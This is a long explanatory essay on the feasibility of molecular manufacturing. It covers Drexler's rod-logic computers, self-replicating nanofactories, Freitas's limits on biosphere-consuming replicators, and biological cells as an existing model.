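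**Motors.** Drexler's motor works like a Van de Graaff generator in reverse. Charge moves on and off a rotor, and electric forces turn the rotor. The charge has to tunnel across a tiny gap, because metal contacts that touched would stick together. Tunnelling current typically changes about tenfold when the gap changes by 0.1 nanometres, so a wobble of 0.02 nanometres would change the current by about 60%. Jones said that *Nanosystems* only outlines this motor, without specifying its materials or testing their stability, although its proponents base very high power estimates on the design.

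This is a gap in a particular design, and there are other ways to drive a machine. A commenter suggested pushing nanoscale parts with diamond or nanotube pistons connected to larger machines. Drexler's 2015 proposal uses light. Hundreds of dye-driven molecules change shape when they absorb a particular colour, and together they move a platform by one step. Some can fail without stopping the platform. He expected more than 1,000 steps a second, far slower than the million reactions a second in *Nanosystems*. He presented it as a candidate design with no prototype.

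The Nanofactory Collaboration estimates that in a good laboratory vacuum (a billionth of a torr), an exposed reactive site would last about 1,000 seconds before a stray molecule contaminated it. A small enough sealed chamber would usually contain no stray molecules. But a factory needs openings to take in feedstock and release products, and Jones, like many people who work with vacuum equipment, thought these openings would cause most of the contamination. Cells have pumps that select particular molecules, but these pumps are flexible and sometimes move the wrong ones.

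If every wrong molecule that gets in spoils one placement, then to keep errors to one in a billion, a factory can admit only about one wrong molecule per billion. Three filters in a row would achieve this if each let through one in a thousand wrong molecules, and if they worked independently and didn't clog. Jones raised clogging as a separate problem. *Nanosystems* has only a rough sketch of a molecular sorting device, and nobody has designed the rigid version in atomic detail and tested it.

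The five challenges don't show that diamond machinery can't work. But few of them had been tested when Jones listed them, and Freitas and Merkle themselves said in 2008 that there had been "zero years" of intense research on such machinery.

### Computers made of sliding rods

Drexler designed a mechanical computer because it was easier to analyse than an electronic one at the same scale. *Nanomedicine, Volume I* (Freitas, 1999) describes how it works. Rods about a nanometre wide slide in channels, and some of them cross at right angles. Each rod has knobs, and when one rod slides forward, one of its knobs can move into the path of a knob on a crossing rod and stop that rod from sliding.

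If a rod in its forward position stands for 1, and either of two input rods can block an output rod by sliding forward, then the output rod can move to 1 only if both inputs are 0. This is a NOR gate, and NOR gates alone are enough to build any logic function. The same is true of NAND gates, which Drexler's design makes with a different arrangement of knobs. The computer stores a bit by trapping a small part on one side or the other of a movable barrier.

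Drexler's benchmark processor has a million gates and 10,000 of these memory cells, called registers. The table compares his calculated figures with those of Nvidia's H100, a widely used AI chip.

| | Rod-logic processor (calculated) | Nvidia H100 (built, 2022) |
|---|---|---|
| Logic | 1 million gates | 80 billion transistors |
| Size | Cube 400 nm on a side | 814 mm² of silicon |
| Clock speed | About 1 GHz | Just under 2 GHz |
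| Work per second | 10⁹ instructions | 10¹⁵ 16-bit operations |
| Power | 60 billionths of a watt | 700 watts |
| Work per joule | About 1.7 × 10¹⁶ | About 1.4 × 10¹² |

An instruction isn't equivalent to a 16-bit operation, and newer AI chips do several times more work per joule than the H100, but Drexler's processor would still be thousands of times more efficient. It would also be tiny, covering an area that holds about 50 transistors on a leading chip.

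Mechanical parts are slower than electronic ones because atoms are much heavier than electrons. Freitas puts the limit for mechanical switching at about 50 trillionths of a second and thinks electronic devices could be 1,000 to 10,000 times faster. Rod logic's advantages are dense packing and low energy use.

The energy figure depends on the gates not erasing bits. Erasing one bit at room temperature must release at least 2.9 × 10⁻²¹ joules of heat, and Drexler's gates release about 220 times less than this per cycle. Their rods slide back along the path they came by, and springs and a flywheel recover most of the energy. Michael Frank, a computer engineer, calculated that ordinary logic, which does erase bits, can't perform more than about 10²² bit operations a second on 100 watts. If every gate in Drexler's processor operates in every cycle, the processor exceeds that limit by more than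 100 times per watt. The registers do have to erase bits, and if all 10,000 of them reset a billion times a second, they account for nearly half of the 60 nanowatts. So the design can tolerate gates that lose more energy than Drexler estimated, but not much more erasing.

Heat would limit how densely people could pack these processors. A single layer of them would give off about 38 watts per square centimetre, less than half as much as an H100. A solid cubic centimetre would give off nearly a million watts, about ten times the 100,000 watts that *Nanosystems* claims a coolant could remove from that volume. At 100,000 watts, the cube could still execute about 10²¹ instructions a second, roughly the number of 16-bit operations a million H100s perform. Claims that molecular manufacturing would produce an enormous amount of computing from little material rest on figures like this, which would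 require processors and cooling channels that nobody has built.

The processor would weigh about 10⁻¹⁶ kilograms, as much as about five billion carbon atoms. At one error per billion placements, it would have about five faults on average, and only one copy in 150 would be perfect, so a factory would have to test the pieces separately or include spares. A much simpler computer for controlling a molecular machine might need only about 70 million atoms, according to *Nanomedicine, Volume I*, and at the same error rate more than nine copies in ten would be perfect.

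Thermal motion could also make a rod slip past the knob that is supposed to block it, because a drive spring gentle enough to waste little energy would hold the rod loosely. Drexler proposes giving the rods extra knobs that hit the channel walls, so that the stiff contact between atoms limits how far a rod moves. Calculations suggest that this can work, but it is one of many details that only a test would settle. Philip Turner's lab notes, *rod logic*, show how to model and simulate such systems in software but include no experiments.

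The closest anyone has come in the laboratory is moving single mechanical elements that did not compute anything by themselves. In 1996, James Gimzewski and colleagues at IBM in Zurich pushed fullerene molecules back and forth along steps in a copper surface, like beads on an abacus. The same year, another group made a mechanical latch about 50 nanometres across, operated it with an atomic force microscope, and noted that it resembled one of Drexler's gates.

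### Links and rotary joints

Jones's friction challenge is most serious for the sliding surfaces in rod logic. In 2018 Merkle, Freitas and colleagues published a design for a mechanical computer that has no sliding surfaces. It uses only stiff links and rotary joints, combined into two devices called locks and balances. A lock has two input links, and moving either one prevents the other from moving. A balance is a link with a pivot in the middle. If one end is locked, pushing the pivot moves the other end. The paper shows that locks and balances are enough for all the logic and memory of a general-purpose computer.

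A molecular joint could be a single carbon–carbon bond that a part turns around, with no sliding surface. In 2017, Tad Hogg, Matthew Moses and Damian Allis estimated the friction of such a joint by simulating how its motion fluctuates at room temperature. Their estimate was about 120 times lower than the friction in a pair of nested nanotubes of similar size. This is a better kind of answer to Jones than an appeal to superlubricity, because it applies to a specific part. But it is still only a calculation, and it assumes that the joint sits in a rigid diamond housing that nobody can make.

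According to the 2018 paper, nobody had yet built a working system this way, although the design is simple enough that ordinary microfabrication might suit it. A microscale version would show that the logic works, but not that a molecular version would save as much energy as the simulations suggest. Only that energy saving would make the molecular version competitive with an electronic chip.

### Silicon patterned atom by atom

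In 2018 Taleana Huff, Robert Wolkow and colleagues at the University of Alberta built electronic logic from single atoms. They used the 1990s method of knocking hydrogen off silicon to expose chosen atoms, each of which can hold an electron. They exposed these atoms in pairs with one movable electron per pair, and the electron's position, left or right, stood for 0 or 1. Electrons in neighbouring pairs repel each other, which passes the signal along. With a few pairs they made a wire and an OR gate, which gives 1 if either input is 1. Huff has since joined CBN and is a co-author of the carbon experiments.

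This gate has been built, unlike rod logic or link logic, but it doesn't do what a chip does. The researchers set its inputs by adding exposed atoms nearby and read the result with the microscope, at about 4 K. No transistor amplified the signal, and the gate drove no other circuit. In 2022 Michelle Simmons's group in Sydney made a more complete device, a chain of ten tiny islands of phosphorus atoms in silicon with electrical connections. It ran near absolute zero and simulated the behaviour of electrons in a molecule. An H100 has 80 billion transistors, works at ordinary temperatures, and is mass-produced.

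Patterning by microscope is slow as well. If a chip needed ten billion gates with ten exposed atoms each, and a tip could expose 1,000 atoms per second, one tip would take about three years to pattern it. Many tips could shorten this, but they would all have to be aligned to the same crystal. The finished circuit would also need a silicon wafer, wiring to the outside world and probably a refrigerator, which would still come from ordinary industry.

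## Self-copying factories and the speed of growth

A single tip taking three years to pattern one chip is an extreme case of a problem that affects every version of molecular manufacturing. One tool can't make anything large, however fast it works. In the article that Finney excerpted, Smalley imagined an assembler placing "up to a billion new atoms" every second. A mole is about 6 × 10²³ atoms, or 12 grams of carbon. If each atom needs one new bond, that assembler would take 6 × 10¹⁴ seconds, or about 19 million years, to make a mole of bonds. Phoenix (2003), in *Design of a Primitive Nanofactory*, assumed a slower machine that placed a million atoms a second, and found that it would take more than a billion years to make one gram of product.

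Chemists can make molecular tools by the trillion, as they do for CBN, but each tool needs something to move it. Chip-making methods could produce arrays of microscopic tips, but a million tips that each placed a million atoms a second would need about 1.6 million years to make a kilogram of diamond. Proponents therefore want the machines to make more machines.

### How long one copy takes

Suppose a tool adds one pair of carbon atoms every second. It would need 5 × 10⁸ seconds, or about 16 years, to build a machine of a billion atoms. If every copy then worked at the same pace, the machines would need 56 rounds of copying, or nearly 900 years, to reach a total mass of one kilogram.

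*Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* quotes a much faster estimate, which differs only in the speed of the tool. A replicator with several arms and a simple computer might need fewer than 150 million atoms, and the estimate assumes a billion to leave a margin. At a million atoms a second, the replicator would copy itself in 1,000 seconds, and the same 56 rounds would take less than 16 hours.

Freitas (2000), in *Some Limits to Global Ecophagy by Biovorous Nanoreplicators, with Public Policy Recommendations*, gave even lower estimates. He thought a free-standing machine with two of Drexler's arms might need only about 70 million atoms, and he put its minimum copying time at about 100 seconds. He thought copying in one second was probably unachievable, because faster arms give off much more heat and hold their positions less accurately.

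CBN's operators currently need minutes for each reaction, so a million placements a second would be roughly 100 million times faster. Smaller machines should close part of that gap. Freitas explains in *Nanomedicine* that a microscope has to shift large parts for each operation, whereas a smaller arm moving at the same speed travels a shorter distance. The rest of the speedup would have to come from skipping the images, which is possible only if the reactions rarely fail.

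### Doubling time

If a system's doubling time stays constant, the mass of its productive equipment after a time t is

M(t) = M₀ × 2^(t/T)

where M₀ is the starting mass and T is the doubling time. The number of doublings needed to reach a mass M is log₂(M/M₀). The table starts from one picogram (10⁻¹⁵ kilograms), about the mass of a bacterium.

| Final mass | Doublings | Time at one hour each | Time at one day each |
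|---|---|---|---|
| One kilogram | 50 | 2 days | 50 days |
| One million tonnes | 80 | 3.3 days | 80 days |
| All living matter (about 5 × 10¹⁵ kg) | 102 | 4.3 days | 102 days |
| The Earth (about 6 × 10²⁴ kg) | 132 | 5.5 days | 132 days |

If the machines doubled their mass every hour, starting with a kilogram of them instead of a picogram would save only two days. The doubling time matters far more, because the total time is proportional to it.

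Copying time and doubling time can differ. If a new machine does nothing until it is finished, the population doubles once per copying time. If every part starts working as soon as it is made, growth is continuous and the mass doubles in about 69% of the copying time. Freitas thinks designers would usually accept the slower method because it is simpler.

The times in the table are lower bounds, because the formula assumes that a planet-sized system can double as quickly as a speck, but the energy required rules this out. Freitas uses Drexler's figure of about 100 megajoules per kilogram of product, for designs not specially made to save energy. At that rate, converting the Earth would take the Sun's total output for 18 days. Half of the conversion happens in the last doubling, so completing that doubling in one hour would take about 200 times the Sun's power. If the heat had to radiate from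 a surface as large as the Earth's, the surface would reach roughly 230,000 kelvin. Drexler thought that nearly reversible chemistry might cut the energy to 0.1 megajoules per kilogram, but the last hour would still take about a fifth of the Sun's output.

On Earth, the electricity supply would limit hourly doubling much earlier. Phoenix estimated that his factory would use 140 kilowatt-hours per kilogram, about five times Freitas's figure. The world generates electricity at an average rate of about 3.5 million megawatts. If factories could use all of it, they could add about 25,000 tonnes an hour, and their growth would stop being exponential once they weighed about that much. Starting from a picogram, they would reach that weight in three days.

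Heat would also limit how much of the Earth the machines could reach. Freitas calculated that a nanomachine would exceed its temperature limit of about 2,000 kelvin at a depth of some 120 kilometres. The rock above that depth is only about 5% of the planet's volume. To use the rest, the machines would have to strip the Earth in layers and wait for each layer to cool, or bring hot rock to the surface and cool it there.

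Faults slow growth at every scale. If only half the copies work, the population grows by 50% in each round instead of 100%, and doubling takes 1.7 rounds. If machines also break down, the population grows only if each one makes more than one working copy before it fails. Each copy of a billion-atom machine built from carbon pairs takes 500 million successful placements, plus the steps that recharge the tools, while CBN's molecules each work only once.

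### Phoenix's nanofactory

Phoenix assumed that someone had already built a fabricator, a programmable machine that could make a block of diamond or another machine about its own size. He based the fabricator on a design by Merkle and worked out how to combine an enormous number of them into a factory that could copy itself.

Each of Phoenix's fabricators makes a block 200 nanometres wide, containing up to 1.4 billion atoms. Machinery joins eight of these blocks into a block twice as wide, then joins eight of the larger blocks, and so on. After 19 rounds the factory has made a diamond cube about 10.5 centimetres on a side, weighing about 4 kilograms. The product can unfold after assembly, so it doesn't have to be a solid cube. The factory is about a metre wide and mostly empty space, and Phoenix put its mass at 9.4 kilograms.

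Almost all the time is spent making the first small blocks, since joining them is quick. Phoenix estimated that making them would take three hours, which means each fabricator places about 130,000 atoms a second. Merkle had calculated 28 hours for a billion atoms, but the way he sent instructions to his machine limited its speed, and he thought its internal parts could run ten times faster. Phoenix called the three-hour figure "plausible, though not defensible", which is fair, because nobody had designed the fabricator in detail.

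Background radiation would break some of the machinery. Phoenix used Drexler's estimate that a cubic micrometre of small parts has up to a 3% chance of damage each year. He therefore gave each group of 8,192 working fabricators another 4,930 as spares, and let the factory switch between them. The spares, walls and control computers add mass, so the factory can't copy itself in a single three-hour cycle. Phoenix estimated that a copy would take three or four cycles, or nine to 12 hours, and that building a factory twice as large would take five or six cycles.

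Phoenix calculated that going from one fabricator to the full factory would take about 40 days if every design worked the first time. Each step would build a system with twice the capacity, and all the steps together would take 250 to 300 cycles. He said that nobody could estimate the real time with any certainty, because engineers would have to debug and redesign the system along the way.

The blogger selenite0 thought that the basic design could work but would need a lot of supporting infrastructure, and disputed that it could start up and copy itself quickly. Phoenix's figures support this criticism. His factory draws about 200 kilowatts and needs nearly two litres a second of coolant carrying ice particles. The 9.4 kilograms don't include a power station, a refrigerator or a plant to purify the feedstock.

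Growth can go no faster than ordinary industry can supply those things, unless the factory makes them itself, in which case the copying time has to include making them. Phoenix suggested that a lightweight solar collector could recover the energy used to make it within a few days. If that takes three days, the collectors for one factory would weigh about 100 kilograms, the amount the factory can make with three days of their power. Each factory would therefore have to make roughly ten times its own mass in collectors before a second one could run. The doubling time would be three or four days instead of half a day, even without counting the refrigerator and purification plant.

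Even so, this would be much faster than any industry has grown. By Phoenix's figures for desert sunlight, each factory would need about 2,000 square metres of collectors to run around the clock. If the whole system doubled every three and a half days, the collectors for one factory and its copies would cover all the dry land on Earth after about 36 doublings, or four months. Exponential growth would have to stop there, unless the factories had another source of power.

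### Free-roaming replicators

Phoenix's factory can copy itself only if someone supplies electricity, coolant, purified chemicals and a design. In *Engines of Creation*, Drexler warned about machines that could copy themselves without any of these. He imagined tough artificial "bacteria" that would feed on almost anything, spread like pollen on the wind and reduce the living world to dust in days. People working on nanotechnology called this the grey goo problem.

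In "Safe Exponential Manufacturing" (2004), Phoenix and Drexler argued against making machines of this kind. Drexler (2004), in *You have been 'grey gooed'*, summarized its message as that systems that don't replicate themselves are a simpler and more efficient way to do molecular manufacturing. The engineering case for this is strong. A free-roaming machine has to find food, break down whatever mixture of chemicals it meets, and keep the unwanted ones away from its reactive tools. It also has to carry its own computer, power supply and chemical plant, which a fabricator in a factory can share with trillions of others. Freitas, who took the danger seriously, also thought that machines able to eat the living world were highly unlikely to arise by accident.

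If Phoenix and Drexler are right, runaway machines are less likely, but growth would not necessarily be slower. Although no single machine in a nanofactory copies itself, the whole factory can make another factory. Someone who wanted a vast number of computers would have little reason to choose free-roaming machines, except perhaps to collect raw material spread thinly over the ground.

### Freitas's limits on consuming the biosphere

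Freitas calculated how fast free-roaming machines could convert living matter into copies of themselves, a process he called ecophagy. He estimated that living things contain 1.1 × 10¹⁵ kilograms of carbon. If growth were continuous and began with one machine with a copying time of 100 seconds, the machines would use all of this carbon in 7,600 seconds, or about two hours. He then worked out what would prevent this.

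The time machines need to spread out is only a weak limit on the speed of growth. Drifting on the wind at about ten metres a second, they would need roughly a month to cover the Earth from one release site. From 100 million evenly spaced sites, they would need only about 200 seconds.

Elements other than carbon could be harder to get. The diamondoid designs available to Freitas contained between 3.7% and 8% sulfur by weight, but the human body, which he used to represent living matter, contains only 0.2%. Machines with the highest sulfur content would have to process about 41 times their own mass of living matter to get enough sulfur, and might copy themselves 41 times more slowly. The need for nitrogen could slow them by a factor of up to 19. Freitas thought designers could avoid much of this slowdown by choosing different materials, which seems right, since neither sulfur nor nitrogen is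 essential to diamond.

Heat was the strictest limit. The Earth's surface has to radiate away whatever heat the machines produce, and it radiates more only by getting hotter. Freitas added the machines' heat to the incoming sunlight and calculated the shortest final doubling time that would keep the average surface temperature below a chosen level. He left out greenhouse gases, so his simplified Earth averages 8 °C before the machines start.

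| Highest average surface temperature | Final doubling at 100 MJ/kg | Final doubling at 0.1 MJ/kg |
|---|---|---|
| 12 °C | 19 months | 14 hours |
| 27 °C | 4 months | 3 hours |
| 100 °C | 12 days | 17 minutes |

At 100 °C, living things would boil, and the machines could no longer use chemistry that depends on liquid water. Freitas thought the higher energy figure was much more likely for machines that had to digest many kinds of living matter. For comparison, plants and other organisms take in about 38 megajoules per kilogram of carbon they fix.

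His main result is that machines slow enough to warm the Earth by only 4 °C would need about 20 months to finish converting living matter, giving people time to notice and respond. By his own method, though, they should need more than three years, because he says elsewhere that the period when heat limits growth lasts about twice as long as the final doubling. If the temperature could rise to 27 °C, heat would begin to slow the machines when they had converted only 0.001% of living matter, and the last 17 doublings would take about seven months.

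Freitas also considered airborne machines that would take carbon from the air and run on sunlight. The smallest that could survive ultraviolet light for long enough would copy themselves in about 46 minutes. Starting from a single machine, they would block out the Sun in two days. Their total output could then no longer rise, because they would be shading one another, and they would need another 72 days to use up the rest of the carbon in the atmosphere. Any machines that depend on sunlight would eventually hit the same limit, because the supply of sunlight is fixed.

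### Turning rock into machines

By mass, the Earth is about 32% iron, 30% oxygen, 16% silicon and 15% magnesium. Carbon makes up perhaps 0.1%, and most of that is probably in the core. The crust is better studied, and Freitas gives its composition as 47% oxygen, 28% silicon, 8% aluminium and only 0.03% carbon.

Freitas estimates that about 10¹⁹ kilograms of carbon are within reach, nearly all of it in carbonate rocks scattered through the crust. Self-copying machines that could use only carbon would run out of it about 19 doublings before their total mass reached that of the Earth. But 10¹⁹ kilograms is enough to cover the planet with more than five metres of solid diamond. Coal alone contains 1–2 × 10¹⁶ kilograms. The limited supply of carbon therefore rules out turning the whole planet into diamondoid machines, but it would not prevent people from making far more computers than they could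 use.

To go further, the machines would need a different chemistry. Most rock is fully oxidised, with its silicon, magnesium and aluminium firmly bonded to oxygen. Separating a kilogram of silicon from the oxygen in silica takes at least 32 megajoules, about the same as making a kilogram of diamond from carbon dioxide. Industry already separates silicon in furnaces and then purifies it, so a factory could use the existing separation process.

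Assembly is the harder part. The machines would need tools that hold silicon, oxygen, aluminium and magnesium atoms and release them in the right places, and a way to recharge each tool. The closest experiments, by CBN and by Oyabu and colleagues, moved silicon atoms but not the other three.

Freitas mentions sapphire, a strong, hard material made of aluminium and oxygen, as an alternative to diamond. But its atoms carry electric charges that attract and repel others in every direction, so a tool carrying one of them would be subject to forces from a wider area than a carbon tool is on hydrogen-covered diamond. Moriarty's warning that a design for one material can't simply be moved to another applies here too.

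Iron is a different problem because metal atoms don't have a fixed number of bonds pointing in fixed directions, and single atoms on a metal surface often slide to a neighbouring site at room temperature. But a factory could cast or roll iron into beams, pipes and heat sinks, and use mechanosynthesis only for the small parts that compute. Much of the conversion would then go at the speed of ordinary metalworking.

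Even with all the right tools, machines using rock as raw material would be short of energy. Freitas puts the heat from natural radioactivity in rock at less than a millionth of a watt per cubic metre, but designs for nanomachines typically need at least 100,000 watts per cubic metre, so the machines would depend on sunlight. Freitas calculated that if they covered all the land and used 30% of the strongest visible sunlight for eight hours a day, they would take about 2.6 years to convert the top centimetre of the ground. At that rate, converting the whole Earth would take about three billion years.

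Finished computers also need power to run. At the *Nanosystems* cooling limit of 100,000 watts per cubic centimetre, all the electricity the world generates would run only about 35 cubic metres of rod-logic processors, which would weigh around 120 tonnes if they were solid diamond. The same electricity could run more processors if each ran more slowly, since Drexler's gates waste less energy per operation at lower speeds, but erasing a bit takes the same energy at any speed. So beyond the first few hundred tonnes of processors, factories would increase the world's computing power mainly by building power supplies.

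## Biology as an existing molecular manufacturing system

Cells have been copying themselves for more than three billion years, using molecular machines that follow stored instructions. Nobody has built a factory that copies itself. Proponents of molecular manufacturing see cells as proof that it can work, but Richard Jones sees them as evidence that diamond machinery is the wrong approach.

### How a ribosome builds a protein

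A ribosome is a machine of RNA and protein about 20 nanometres across. It moves along a strand of messenger RNA, a temporary copy of a gene. Each three-letter group in the strand, called a codon, specifies one amino acid. The amino acids arrive on transfer RNAs, small adaptor molecules with three letters at one end that pair with a codon. Enzymes load each kind of transfer RNA with the right amino acid beforehand.

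*Deducing the Kinetics of Protein Synthesis In Vivo*, a modelling study, describes how a ribosome adds each amino acid to a protein. The ribosome exposes a codon, and transfer RNAs carrying amino acids drift in at random. Those that don't match fall off. Near matches usually fall off too, but very occasionally one stays and its amino acid goes into the protein by mistake. When a matching one stays, the ribosome joins its amino acid to the growing chain and moves on by three letters. In fast-growing *E. coli*, a common gut bacterium, this cycle repeats up to about 20 times a second. Several ribosomes can follow one another along the same strand, roughly 300 letters apart, according to *Kinetic Modeling of the Genetic Information Processes in a Minimal Cell*.

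A wrong transfer RNA has two chances to fall off the ribosome, one before and one after a helper protein spends chemical energy. Drexler noted in 1981 that the final error rate is roughly the rate of mistakes multiplied by the fraction of them that checking misses.

Even so, ribosomes are not very accurate. *E. coli* inserts about one wrong amino acid in every 1,000 to 10,000, according to *D-stem mutation in an essential tRNA increases translation speed*. Researchers have known since the 1960s of mutant ribosomes that make fewer mistakes, but these work more slowly, and the bacteria that carry them grow more slowly. The same paper reports a transfer RNA mutation that makes translation faster but less accurate. *Protein aggregation as a bistable switch in bacterial cell fate* cites a model in which 20% to 23% of new proteins contain at least one wrong amino acid.

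A million-atom diamond part would need an error rate 1,000 to 10,000 times lower than that of protein synthesis. Cells can tolerate these errors because a typical bacterial protein has only about 300 amino acids, many substitutions do no harm, and the cell makes many copies and breaks down some of the defective ones. Cells copy DNA more accurately. *Aminoacyl-tRNA synthetases* puts the error rate at about one in 100 million, which is still 1,000 times higher than the rate Drexler quoted in 1981 for some organisms more complex than bacteria.

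### How fast cells copy themselves

The proteins in one *E. coli* ribosome contain about 7,500 amino acids. At 20 amino acids a second, a ribosome takes a little over six minutes to make the protein for another. Ribosomes also have to make the cell's other proteins. A fast-growing *E. coli* has about 70,000 ribosomes and about 2.5 billion amino acids in its proteins, or 36,000 per ribosome, which take 30 minutes to join. New ribosomes start work as soon as they are complete, so the doubling time is about 69% of that, or 21 minutes, which is close to what biologists measure.

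How quickly a cell doubles depends heavily on how much it has to make for itself:

| Organism | What it lives on | Fastest doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| *Vibrio natriegens*, a salt-marsh bacterium | Rich broth | Just under 10 minutes |
| *E. coli* | Rich broth | About 20 minutes |
| *E. coli* | Sugar and mineral salts | About an hour |
| *Synechococcus* UTEX 2973, a photosynthetic bacterium | Light, carbon dioxide and mineral salts | About 2 hours |
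| *Wolffia microscopica*, a tiny floating plant | Light, air and mineral salts | About 30 hours |

*E. coli* growing in rich broth takes in ready-made amino acids, much as a nanofactory would take in purified acetylene. *Synechococcus* makes everything from simple materials, yet it doubles in about a fifth of the nine to 12 hours that Phoenix estimated for a factory supplied with electricity, coolant and purified chemicals.

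The two-hour figure comes from a laboratory culture with bright light and extra carbon dioxide. At that rate, a single cell's descendants would reach the mass of the Earth in 11 days if nothing limited their growth. Photosynthetic plankton in the oceans contain about a billion tonnes of carbon and take in about 50 billion tonnes a year, so they replace themselves about once a week, roughly 80 times slower than the laboratory culture. They run short of light, nitrogen, phosphorus or iron, and other organisms eat them. Similar shortages could also limit a nanofactory, though predators probably would not.

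### What cells prove

Cells prove that molecular machines can copy themselves within hours from light, air, water and minerals. This establishes most of the third premise without relying on calculations. Fast copying also doesn't require a million placements a second. A ribosome adds only about 300 atoms a second, but it adds them in prefabricated groups and has to make only a tiny share of the new cell. A designer of diamond machines could likewise give each machine a great many small tools that assemble ready-made parts.

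Biological systems are much weaker evidence that the machines could be diamondoid. Apart from finishing a chain, a ribosome carries out one reaction, which joins one amino acid to the next. Random motion brings it the amino acids. The finished chain folds up by itself, mainly because some of its links repel water and others attract it. Diamond can't fold into shape from a chain, so a machine would have to put each piece in its final place. Freitas points out in *Nanomedicine* that mechanical systems would also move materials along fixed channels, whereas most biological systems rely on diffusion.

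Some cells make hard materials. Diatoms, a group of single-celled algae, build shells of silica, and certain bacteria grow crystals of magnetite that work as compass needles. Proteins help determine where these minerals form and what shape they take, but they don't place the atoms one at a time, and no two diatom shells have the same arrangement of atoms.

The absence of better molecular machines in organisms doesn't show that they are impossible, because evolution can reach only what it can build up to in small steps. Drexler argued in 1981 that if their absence did show this, bone would have to be a better material than graphite composite, and nerves would have to be faster than wires. Similarly, solar panels turn over 20% of sunlight into electricity, while most crops store around 1% of it. But this gives no positive reason to think that diamond machines will work, and solar panels, unlike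 crops, don't make copies of themselves.

### Jones's case for soft machines

Jones argued in *The future of nanotechnology* (Physics World, 2004) that people should build molecular machines the way cells do, from soft materials that work in water. He wrote that engineers can't simply shrink a large machine, because conditions are so different at such small scales. Water behaves like a very thick liquid, and a swimming bacterium that stops its motor coasts for less than the width of an atom. Water molecules constantly hit the machine's parts, making them shake and bend. Surfaces also stick together strongly.

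Cells make use of both thermal motion and stickiness. Kinesin, a protein that hauls cargo inside cells, walks along a fibre on two feet. Thermal motion swings the free foot until it lands on the next binding site, eight nanometres ahead. Chemical energy makes the feet grip and let go in the right order, so the protein rarely steps backwards. Parts with matching surfaces also meet by random motion and stick together. In this way, more than 50 proteins and a few strands of RNA can assemble into a working ribosome in a test tube.

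Jones (2009), in *Challenges in Soft Nanotechnology*, describes a limit on self-assembly. Molecules that settle into a structure unaided must contain all the information needed to specify it. Designers can add information from outside, for example by patterning the surface on which the molecules assemble. Assembler arms would take this further, because the machine's program would supply nearly all the information.

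Jones expected rigid machinery to be the approach least likely to produce results, though he didn't think it broke any physical law. His argument is strong for machines that work in water, such as medical devices in the bloodstream, but much weaker for a sealed factory in a vacuum, where no water would hit the parts. Heat would still shake the parts and their surfaces would still stick, but designers can calculate both effects and have tried to allow for them.

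In a 2008 *IEEE Spectrum* article, quoted in the Foresight Institute's *Which way(s) to advanced nanotechnology*, Jones wrote that if rigid devices worked only in a vacuum and at low temperatures, their economic importance "would be virtually nil". This is doubtful for computers, because chip plants already carry out many of their steps in vacuum chambers, and people would buy processors that had to stay in a sealed case. Needing temperatures near absolute zero would be a more serious problem.

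He also argued that evolution has had billions of years to adapt life to the physics of this scale, and said he would be very surprised if people could do better. But evolution selected for survival, which requires cells to find food, repair themselves and fight off competitors. People might be unable to match cells at all of this and still be able to build machines that are better at arithmetic.

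Jones asks "why diamond?" on Soft Machines and says that useful systems must process energy and information as well as make things. In *Molecular nanotechnology, Drexler and Nanosystems*, also on Soft Machines, he adds that diamond's strength matters much less for these jobs. He is right that a computer doesn't need a strong material, but it does need one that switches quickly, and by his own account soft systems for processing information had "only just begun" in 2009.

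### Straight to diamond, or through proteins

Biology could also be a starting point rather than a model for the finished machines. In 1981, Drexler proposed protein machines that would build harder ones. He expected the protein machines to perform more kinds of chemistry than amino acids alone would allow, because enzymes already hold metal ions and other useful groups. He wanted a second generation because he expected water and moderate temperatures to limit the first. Yudkowsky's scenario, quoted in the online essay *Diamondoid bacteria nanobots*, also starts from proteins.

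Freitas and Merkle wanted to skip the proteins and build diamond directly with microscopes. Drexler's disagreement with them became public at the end of 2008, when he wrote on his blog Metamodern that diamond synthesis "seems almost irrelevant to progress toward advanced nanosystems". The blogger Al Fin copied the passage on 27 December in *Eric Drexler Renounces Diamond, Takes Vow of Poverty, Praises Fool's Gold* (2008), and described it as a public statement made that day. The Foresight Institute's *Why the DMS debate is a good thing for nanotech* confirms that Drexler posted an essay preferring biochemistry and solution chemistry, but doesn't quote the passage.

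This wasn't much of a change of mind, though Al Fin's headline makes it sound like one. Drexler had started from proteins in 1981, and Jones had described him as favouring soft approaches some years before the post. As Al Fin explains, Drexler had always treated diamond as an extreme test case. If his calculations held for diamond, they should hold for almost anything.

Drexler favored avoiding diamond because he considered its synthesis difficult and unnecessary at that stage, and thought the likely ways of making a tiny piece would be hard to extend. He cited Zyvex, a nanotechnology company that had simulated diamond mechanosynthesis and concluded that the physics would work but that the process was impractical in the laboratories of the day. Zyvex chose silicon instead, using a method in which the only mechanically directed step was removing hydrogen. Drexler also considered pyrite (fool's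 gold) better than diamond. One advantage is that pyrite can form in water at moderate temperatures, where a protein machine could work on it.

The Foresight Institute compared the staged route to a long, winding river road and the direct route to a shortcut through dangerous mountain passes, and recommended trying both. Earlier that year, *Nanotechnology Roadmap for Atomically Precise Manufacturing Now Available* (Peterson, 2008) had announced a plan covering several routes. More than 70 researchers and business people had worked on the plan for three years, and its steering committee included Drexler, DNA nanotechnology founder Nadrian Seeman, and a Zyvex executive.

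Little progress followed at first. The Foresight Institute's *What kind of nanomachines will advanced nanotechnology use* later criticised the lack of substantial effort since 2008 to answer that question. Drexler and the scientist Adam Marblestone told Open Philanthropy (2016) about a workshop whose participants had agreed on a more modest target, a printer that would place molecular building blocks with atomic precision. The organisers afterwards thought a first version would be easier to build and fund than they had supposed. Nobody seems to have demonstrated one since.

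Each side has been partly right. Freitas and Merkle's direct approach produced the CBN experiments, the best evidence so far that positioned chemistry works. But those experiments used silicon, as Zyvex had, and diamond is still too difficult. The first stage of Drexler's plan has succeeded beyond what most chemists expected in 1981, but no protein machine has built a harder machine. *Soft Machines* said it was unclear how anyone would get from soft systems to hard ones, and that step is still the weakest part of the plan.

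### What people can make with proteins and DNA

David Baker shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry for designing proteins by computer. Until recently, designed enzymes were poor catalysts that needed a lot of laboratory improvement. In 2025 Dina Listov, Sarel Fleishman and colleagues designed enzymes for the Kemp elimination, a test reaction that no natural enzyme is known to have evolved to perform. The best one, made without rounds of screening, carried out 30 reactions a second and was about as efficient as a typical natural enzyme. The same year, Anna Lauko, Baker and colleagues designed enzymes that split a molecule in several chemical steps and whose shapes are unlike those of the natural enzymes that do this.

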